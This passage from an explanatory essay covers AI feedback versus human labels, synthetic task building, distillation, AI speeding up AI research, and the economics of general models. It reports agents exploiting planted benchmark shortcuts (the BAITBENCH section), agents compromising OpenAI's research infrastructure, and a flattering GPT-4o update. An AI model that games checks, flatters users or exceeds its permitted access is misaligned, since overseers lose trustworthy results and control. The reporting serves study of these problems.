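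*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI feedback directly. In the results below, the first two columns show how often human judges preferred the trained model's output to the same model's output before reinforcement learning, and the last shows how many replies they considered harmless.

| Source of feedback | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
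| None | – | – | 64% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| A larger model | 71% | 63% | 88% |
| A model of the same size | 68% | – | – |
| A model of the same size, scoring each answer directly | 74% | 66% | – |

In the last row, the grading model supplied the reward directly, without a separate reward model. It assigned a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the weighted average became the reward. An answer with a 50% chance of a 7, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 6 would get 7.1. For helpful replies, the grader was an exact copy of the model at the start of training, so the model improved by learning from its own grades.

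### What a label costs

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of producing pairs of answers with the better one labelled. An 8-billion-weight model wrote the conversations and answers, and a 32-billion-weight model compared each pair 32 times and took a majority vote. The prices are commercial rates from July 2026.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
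|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 273 million at $0.05 per million | 24 million at $0.08 per million | $16 |
| Judging | 958 million at $0.29 per million | 1,313 million at $0.59 per million | $1,053 |

The 105,128 usable pairs cost about $1,068 in total, or roughly one cent each. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that human labels would cost $1.30 per pair, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. At that price, the same number of pairs would cost about $137,000, nearly 130 times as much. With one judgment per pair instead of 32, the model-made pairs would cost about a twentieth of a cent each. Neither estimate includes the researchers' own time.

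Banerjee and colleagues compared cheap model-made labels with human ones by training three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, spending equal amounts on each kind of data. For training a helpful assistant, $1,000 bought 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 model-made ones. The model-made data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. At $1,000, one model got worse and more often stopped in the middle of a sentence. Human labels overtook the best model-made results only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summaries, human labels never caught up. Splitting the budget between the two sources didn't help.

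A language model also judged which trained model gave better answers. This could have favoured models trained on model-made data. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 66% to 78% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. The check was small but showed no sign of a serious problem.

For a leading laboratory, $137,000 is a minor expense. The saving in time probably matters more.

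### Judges with preferences of their own

Model judges have systematic biases. They can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues asked for each judgment twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Judges can also favour answers from their own model or model family, which is harder to correct.

Counting how often a judge picks its own answers isn't enough to measure this preference, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several ways to separate preference from quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses one of them, comparing each judge's ranking of a medical answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. The preference remained with or without a rubric, and hiding the models' names barely reduced it.

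Judge models can favour their own model families to varying degrees. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6% compared with the other judges. The researchers took a majority vote across judges from different families, which reduces the influence of any one family.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise, because random errors cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that every label shares. Asking one judge 32 times therefore makes its verdict more stable but does not correct its bias. Some developers send most comparisons to a model and the difficult ones to people.

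### Building tasks with automatic checkers

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks needs many problems with reliable checkers, and models can now build these too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a system that creates tasks to be done in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. One agent researches a real professional problem. Another writes the instructions, a reference solution and a private checker, and sets up the computer environment. A separate agent then attempts the task, seeing only the instructions and the environment.

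This attempt can expose faults in the task. For example, if the environment already contains the function an agent is supposed to write, the agent may only have to change one number. The builder then removes the shortcut, and the separate agent tries again.

The researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each of the system's 1,535 tasks twice, kept 2,852 records of its work, and fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on them. The Qwen model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 41.6% to 55.8%. The same model had reached 52.8% with another method and about 32,000 records, so careful task design seems to have made up for a much smaller dataset. The share of office automation tasks it completed also rose, from 5.5% to 17.2%.

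Models can also adjust the difficulty of tasks. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) had one model write questions, answers and scoring programs. It made new versions of a task easier or harder depending on how many models had solved the previous version. Filters removed near-duplicates and tasks that no model could solve.

Dai and colleagues used the tasks to choose among models made by blending the weights of existing ones. They counted a question as solved by a team of three 7-billion-weight models if any of the three answered it correctly, and gave a single 72-billion-weight model one attempt. On average across several benchmarks, the team's score was 3.85 percentage points higher. The team beat three attempts by one ordinary 7-billion-weight model by only 0.40 points, so most of its advantage over the large model seems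 to have come from the extra attempts.

### Models that exploit the checker

Automatic checkers also allow reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on prediction tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task, the same data sources, such as individual users, appeared in both the training set and the public test. An agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning a general rule, but this shortcut failed on a hidden test with new users.

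The agents' final solutions exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs. Warning them against such methods reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Two model judges decided which runs exploited a shortcut, and they showed no significant leniency toward models from their own families. Results on the hidden test supported their decisions, since scores dropped much further there in the runs they had marked than in the others.

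These experiments measured how agents behave after training. If a developer used the public score as a reward, reinforcement learning would make the shortcut more common. Basing the reward on data the agent never sees is a better safeguard than a warning. Private checkers help for the same reason, though an agent can still exploit any mistake in what they check.

### Learning from a stronger model

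The terminal experiment is an example of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). FineWeb-Edu's classifier and reward models trained on AI feedback are other examples. The teacher can provide its confidence in an answer as well as the answer itself. Lee and colleagues' grader, for instance, might give one summary a 60% chance of being better than another, so the reward model would also learn that the choice was close.

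Distillation can make abilities much cheaper to use, because a small student model costs less to run than its teacher. It contributes less directly to progress at the frontier, since a developer that already has the best model gets a cheaper version of it. Competitors with access to that model's output can use distillation to catch up.

### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

A student model that only imitates its teacher also learns the teacher's errors, but some of these methods let the student do better. Grading can be easier than writing, so a model can improve by learning from its own grades, as Lee and colleagues' model did. The information can also come from a source other than the teacher. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1 billion weights rewrote web pages well enough to help train students with 6.2 billion, because the facts came from the pages.

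An automatic checker makes larger improvements possible. Suppose a teacher solves a hard problem on 10% of its attempts. In 16 independent attempts, it has an 81% chance of solving the problem at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). A developer can keep only the solutions that pass the checker and train a student on them. The student may then solve such problems most of the time, more reliably than its teacher, and become the teacher for harder problems. Researchers disagree about whether such training also produces abilities that the teacher never had.

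The checker has to be very accurate, especially on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct solution but also 5% of wrong ones. If the teacher is right 10% of the time, about 31% of the accepted solutions will be wrong (0.045 / 0.145). If the teacher is right only 1% of the time, about 83% will be wrong (0.0495 / 0.0595), and the student will mostly learn mistakes.

A program that checks formal proofs can meet this standard, but a model judging advice or prose usually can't. So this route to faster progress will probably help more in mathematics and programming than in open-ended work.

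## How much general-purpose models speed up AI research

Besides preparing data, researchers improving a language model write training code, investigate crashed runs, design tests and decide which ideas deserve a large experiment. A general-purpose model can take on many of these jobs from a written request, such as "find out why last night's run slowed down, and fix it if the change is small", without anyone first building a tool for diagnosing slow runs. Such delegation is the second way zero-shot ability could speed up progress toward AGI. There is now a good deal of evidence about it, though much comes from the companies doing the delegating.

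### What the general model contributes

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Zero-shot ability explains only part of this success, because developers train leading models heavily on programming, the harness lets an agent read files and run commands, and an engineer still made the final decision. The general model contributes flexibility, since the same agent can go from repairing a pipeline to summarizing 40 experiments with only a new request.

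Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, depends much more on specialised software around the model. General Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. But an engineer has to write a test for each new problem, so the system is closer to a specialised optimiser than to an assistant that can work from a request alone.

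Figures on agents inside AI companies measure the combination of model, training, tools and supervision, so they can't be used to determine how much a model would achieve with a written request alone.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or rule out help. In the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

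OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives estimates for tasks that agents completed unaided. The table combines these estimates with usage figures from both reports.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 |
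| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 (August) | $2,400 |

In September, OpenAI explained how it had made an earlier set of success estimates, though it may have changed the method since. An AI agent reviewed researchers' sessions, estimated how long a person would need for each task, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The method has a big advantage over a benchmark because it measures real work. But tasks with a clear outcome may be easier for agents, and a flaw in the agent that reviewed the sessions would affect every estimate.

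The agents improved, but the rise from 23% to 46% may also reflect the change in the mix of tasks, and researchers may have learned which ones to delegate.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this kind of uneven profile "jagged".

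People still mostly chose what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced in August, and staff complained in interviews about the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes three measures, one of which is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take people to do, and Claude itself produces some of the ratings.

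*My picture of the present in AI* offers an outsider's guess that agents speed up engineering most at Anthropic, less at OpenAI and much less at Google DeepMind, partly because Google's models were weaker at coding. That guess predates Gemini 4, so it may be out of date.

### Why a finished task may save little time

Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 30, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the researcher spends on average

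0.25 + 0.5 + (1 − p) × 3 hours

At March's success rate of 23%, this comes to 3.06 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without an agent. At October's 46%, it comes to 2.37 hours, a saving of about a fifth. The success rate doubled, but the researcher's output rose by much less. Researchers can do better than these figures by delegating only suitable tasks and working on something else in the meantime, or worse if a mistake gets past the check and ruins a later experiment.

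Time saved can overstate the value of the work. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long software engineers' output would have taken without AI. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. METR researcher Kwa (2026) gives the example of a diagram showing how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. If the diagram would take two working days by hand and an agent makes it in an hour, the calculated saving is 15 hours, even though nobody would have made the diagram by hand.

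In a METR survey (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months' access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6).

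It is hard to know how much to trust these answers. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey, possibly because they knew that developers in an earlier METR trial had badly misjudged their own speed. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

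### Controlled trials with programmers

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

A second trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives the following estimates of how AI changed the time per task.

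| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks most suited to AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers did other work while an agent ran, which made their reported hours hard to interpret.

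*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. These estimates are far below the doubling in METR's survey, but the survey asked about a later date and about value rather than speed.

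The trials are good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. They are much weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up research at OpenAI in late 2026, where researchers have far better models and often run several agents at once. METR is redesigning the experiment because the developers are increasingly reluctant to work without AI, which makes the old design unreliable. Their reluctance is also weak evidence that the tools have improved.

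### From faster coding to faster research

Even a real and large saving on one kind of work speeds up the whole by less. Suppose that a research project takes 100 hours, half of them spent coding, and that coding becomes ten times faster. The project now takes 5 + 50 = 55 hours, so it goes about 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times faster,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

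Even if coding took no time, the overall speed-up would rise only to a factor of 2. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement to one calculation cut Gemini's training time by just 1%. That calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the total.

This formula assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before. But researchers might change how they work when code is cheap, for example by testing ten versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best. Kwa uses a standard economic model that allows for such changes:

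research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5, producing ten times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2. So the same tenfold improvement in coding could speed up research by 1.8 times or 3.2 times, depending on how well extra code can substitute for other work.

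Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. With β at 0.5, Kwa's model converts this to about 2.8 (√8) times the output per researcher. Kwa also argues that the eightfold increase is evidence against a strict bottleneck. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, researchers could use at most twice as much of it, so they would have no reason to write eight times as much.

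That argument assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as before. The second assumption is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more code for a task when they could use AI, about 1.83 times as many lines by a rough central estimate. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much useful code, which the formula converts to only 2.1 times the output. One reader of Kwa's note describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, which would mean much of the extra code adds little.

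Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times the output per researcher, from coding agents alone. Other people at METR disagree with the analysis.

### Computing power, waiting and review

More productive researchers still need processors to run their experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI progress:

pace of research = (output per researcher)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

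If computing power stays the same, multiplying output per researcher by 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which under the same formula would raise the pace by a factor of 1.6 even if agents contributed nothing (3^0.45 ≈ 1.6).

A more pessimistic view is that large experiments are a strict bottleneck. Some ideas that work on small models fail on big ones, so a laboratory has to test its best candidates at scale, and the number of processors it has limits how many it can test. If a project needs 10 days of human work followed by 20 days of training runs, making the human work ten times faster shortens the project from 30 days to 21, a speed-up of only about 1.4 times.

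Agents could ease this limit by stopping unpromising runs early, catching bugs before a run starts and making the code more efficient. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents can't explain the whole increase. That month, OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the model's use of processors for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Extra work on other models soon offset about 85% of the drop, as we would expect if researchers had more experiments than their processors could handle.

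Checking takes time as well. If each piece of an agent's work takes half an hour to review, one researcher can approve at most 16 pieces in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. OpenAI's release of mathematics manuscripts shows how this burden can grow. The company withdrew three, revised 14 others the day after publication, and made further corrections later in October. Formal proofs reduce the need for review, but a claim such as "this change to the training data made the model better" has no formal proof.

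Agents can also cause delays. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security. Developers may also choose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown the same weekend the company published its September figures.

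### An outside assessment of Anthropic

Tests of research skill don't settle how these effects add up. In July 2026, METR noted that most such tests lack a good human comparison, and that an agent might solve textbook problems without being able to improve a leading laboratory's highly optimised methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how fast Anthropic's models were actually improving.

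METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

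METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Kwa's calculation gives almost the same number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate in August was also just below 2.

I wouldn't put much weight on this agreement, because all three estimates are for one company and depend heavily on judgment. Their baselines also differ. Kwa compares researchers with and without coding agents, while METR compares one period with an earlier one in which researchers already had some help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

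The estimates are still better evidence for the acceleration claim than counts of tasks or lines of code. They also matter for Anthropic's safety rules. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

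### Why a faster pace doesn't identify the cause

One good result on a steady trend can look like an acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the trend in METR's time horizons. The model was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the margin of error, and about on trend at 80%. Todd also explains that many people expect the trend to steepen because a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months.

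Even a clear acceleration can have several causes. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up relative to a straight-line trend from 2023, apparently because of the arrival of reasoning models. AI assistance may have helped researchers develop those models, but a new training method can produce a jump without such help. Larger budgets, more processors and better data could also speed up progress. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how much work each laboratory would have done without its AI agents. METR's trials tried to measure this for individual programmers.

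### Whether safety research will keep up

OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also work on safety. But in September, OpenAI warned that it could not assume safety research would keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Agents may also speed up safety research less than capabilities research. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-specified tasks, and The Rundown AI points out that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals, which includes some safety research. A team trying to raise a model's score on a programming test can measure the effect of each change, but a team studying how a model behaves when nobody is watching first has to work out what to measure. If agents doubled the pace of capabilities research but made safety research only 1.3 times as fast, one year would yield two years of capabilities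 research at the old pace and less than 16 months of safety research.

A developer can offset such a difference by giving safety work more of its agents and processors. OpenAI did this briefly after the security problems in July. Until 6 August, it devoted most of its processors for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models to testing new safety and security measures.

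## How wide use pays for development, and what it may crowd out

Zero-shot ability could also speed up progress by bringing in money. A model that can attempt any task a person can describe has far more potential customers than one built for a single task, and those customers share the cost of training it. Some prominent researchers accept that this brings in huge sums but think the money funds the wrong kind of research.

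### One training bill for every task

The average cost of using a model once is

cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

Suppose a specialized model costs $200,000 to build, including its labelled data, and $0.001 per use to run. A general model costs $1 billion to train and $0.01 per use to run, because it is much larger. If people use the general model 100 billion times, training adds $0.01 to each use, so each use costs $0.02, whatever the task.

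| Times people need the task | Specialized model, per use | General model, per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 | $0.02 |
| 1 million | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| 100 million | $0.003 | $0.02 |

The specialized model becomes cheaper at about 10.5 million uses ($200,000 / $0.019). Few tasks are that common. If the 100 billion uses were spread evenly over a million tasks, building a specialized model for each would cost $200 billion.

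Accuracy can matter more than running costs. If the specialized model makes five fewer mistakes per 100 uses, and each mistake costs a company $1, it saves another 5 cents per use and pays for itself after about 2.9 million uses. These prices are invented, but they show why a bank might build its own model to sort every incoming payment and still use a general one for an analyst's occasional question.

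### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg tried to combine the two approaches. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 50 billion weights, trained on about half financial text (363 billion tokens) and half general text (345 billion). Bloomberg had spent decades gathering the financial text. The researchers expected specialization to help because small models trained only on science or medicine had beaten larger general ones in those fields. On financial tasks, BloombergGPT beat the general models they compared it with by wide margins.

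OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before the paper appeared. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested GPT-4 on many of the same tasks. The last column of the table gives scores for much smaller models, each trained for a single task. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot | BloombergGPT | Small specialized model |
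|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 83 | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular topic | 87.2 | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 84.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 36.1 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Calculations from reports, in conversation | 76.5 | – | 43.4 | 61.2 |

BloombergGPT had examples in its prompt for every task except the last. Even so, GPT-4 beat it on four of the five without any.

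Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because it was larger. OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, and it may have seen some of the datasets in training, since they were public. The comparison therefore doesn't show that general training text is better than financial text. But for a company deciding whether to build its own model, GPT-4's better results matter more than the reasons for them.

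The small models did much better than BloombergGPT. They matched GPT-4 on sentiment and clearly beat it at sorting headlines and finding names. But their performance depended heavily on their training text. The best model at finding names, an older statistical method, scored 82.7 when trained on similar agreements and 17.2 when trained on a general collection.

### Where specialized models still win

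General models have improved greatly since 2023, but small models are still much cheaper to run. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker Nvidia, estimate that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They argue that agents spend most of their time on a few narrow, repetitive jobs that a small model could do. The two kinds of model can also be used together. For example, a large general model and a small classifier were both used to choose pages for FineWeb-Edu.

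Small specialized systems have sometimes been more accurate too. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* described a network with only 7 million weights, trained from scratch on puzzles. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several leading language models of the time. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) described a program that uses no neural network and searches for the shortest set of rules that explains a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each, over 5,000 times less than the winner of the 2025 contest.

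GPT-6.2 Astra now solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-2, so the lead in accuracy didn't last. The cost difference is still very large, which matters to anyone with millions of similar puzzles to solve.

A customer with one narrow need also can't assume that the next general model will meet it better. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. GPT-6 Astra's price per token was 2.5 times as high, but it used fewer tokens, so the cost per task rose by about 75%. The bank in the earlier example would pay more for a slightly worse result.

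### What people ask for

The economic argument depends on people having many different uses for a general model. The largest study of these uses is Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published with outside economists in September 2025. By July of that year, about 700 million people a week were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages, enough to reach the 100 billion uses in the example above in under six weeks. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, and about 73% were unrelated to work.

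Later studies partly match these findings. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), writing accounts for 38.3% of work conversations, compared with 39.6% in OpenAI's worldwide data. Outside work, Australians in the sample asked for practical guidance much less often than users worldwide. That difference may be due to the sample, which comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access.

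Software sorts the conversations in all these studies, and some categories are unreliable. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, checked its software's labels against human ones. The two matched well on whether a conversation was for work, study or personal use. But when the software labelled a conversation as users expressing themselves, the human label matched only 35% of the time.

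Three broad groups could still contain a wide variety of requests. Anthropic's Economic Index gives more detail by matching conversations with Claude to a standard American list of work tasks. Its January 2026 report found more than 3,000 tasks. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and the most common, correcting errors in software, made up about 6%. The remaining conversations, roughly three quarters of the total, were spread over thousands of less common tasks, where the general model has its cost advantage.

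Even this list leaves out much of the variety in requests. "Correcting errors in software" covers millions of different errors, and a request that only one person will ever make has no entry. But a rare request is not necessarily a new kind of task. A wedding speech for a beekeeper is unique, but a model trained on thousands of wedding speeches can write it without much generalization. The usage studies therefore support the economic case for general models much better than they support the claim that wide use is evidence of general ability.

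### From users to processors

Developers earn money from this use through subscriptions and per-token fees. When Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 4.5 cents. One answer costs little, but an agent can use millions of tokens in an afternoon.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. AI companies spend much of their money on processors. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% from data centers (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges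 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*).

Current customers pay for only part of AI development. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). Lenders and shareholders are paying for computing power now because they expect more revenue later. If that revenue doesn't come, investment could fall much faster than use.

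The processors matter to the acceleration claim because researchers need them for experiments. In the rough formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, doubling computing power raises the pace of research by about 37% if output per researcher stays the same (2^0.45 ≈ 1.37). But most of the new processors don't go to experiments, since they're needed to answer requests from the customers who pay for them.

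It is also unclear how much of the revenue depends on breadth. Programming is a small part of ChatGPT use but made up more than a third of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's first Economic Index report, in February 2025, and companies pay well for it. A model that could only program might have earned a large share of the money, but it would probably have been harder to sell at first because people had no reason to expect it to work. ChatGPT attracted its first hundred million users with poems, essays and homework as much as with code.

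### What developers learn from users

Users also supply information, such as the customer prompts that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. No research team could think of all the ways hundreds of millions of people phrase requests, or find all the mistakes those users come across.

The most valuable conversations are often unavailable, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. People's reactions can also mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Users' ratings helped cause the fault, but users also noticed it at once, after OpenAI's own tests had failed to stop its release.

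### Chollet's charge against OpenAI

François Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had "basically set back progress towards AGI by quite a few years", probably five to ten.

Chollet's first complaint was about secrecy. He said that four years earlier, laboratories had published all their best results, and that OpenAI had ended this practice. Mike Knoop, who started the ARC Prize with Chollet, made the same complaint in the interview. He said that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini gave no technical detail, even though open publication had produced the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models.

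Chollet's second reason was that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He thought progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, even though the field had perhaps a thousandth as many people, because they were trying more kinds of ideas. He regarded language models as "an off-ramp on the path to AGI", so in his view spending on them diverted money from AGI.

Chollet agreed that language models could automate many jobs, as long as the work didn't change much, and he expected larger models to bring further benefits. But he said they lacked a way to deal with novelty. His puzzles, he explained, could be solved by a program search, which combines a few hundred simple operations in long sequences, or by a language model, which combines millions of learned fragments in short ones. He expected the best results from something in between.

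### What Chollet has said since

When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC would put the field on track for AGI, Chollet answered "quite possibly", provided the model hadn't been trained with the test in mind. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public puzzles, so it didn't meet his condition. Chollet still called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

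Pixel Magazine reports that after GPT-6 Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. His view of what systems built on language models can do has changed a lot. He may still believe that OpenAI set the field back several years, because a field can advance quickly after a delay.

The two positions are hard to reconcile. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032. If OpenAI delayed it by five to ten years, it would otherwise have arrived between 2022 and 2027. Each year Chollet takes off his forecast makes that range a year earlier and less believable. He could reply that language models delayed the field at first and have since made up the lost time, but that would weaken the claim that they were an off-ramp.

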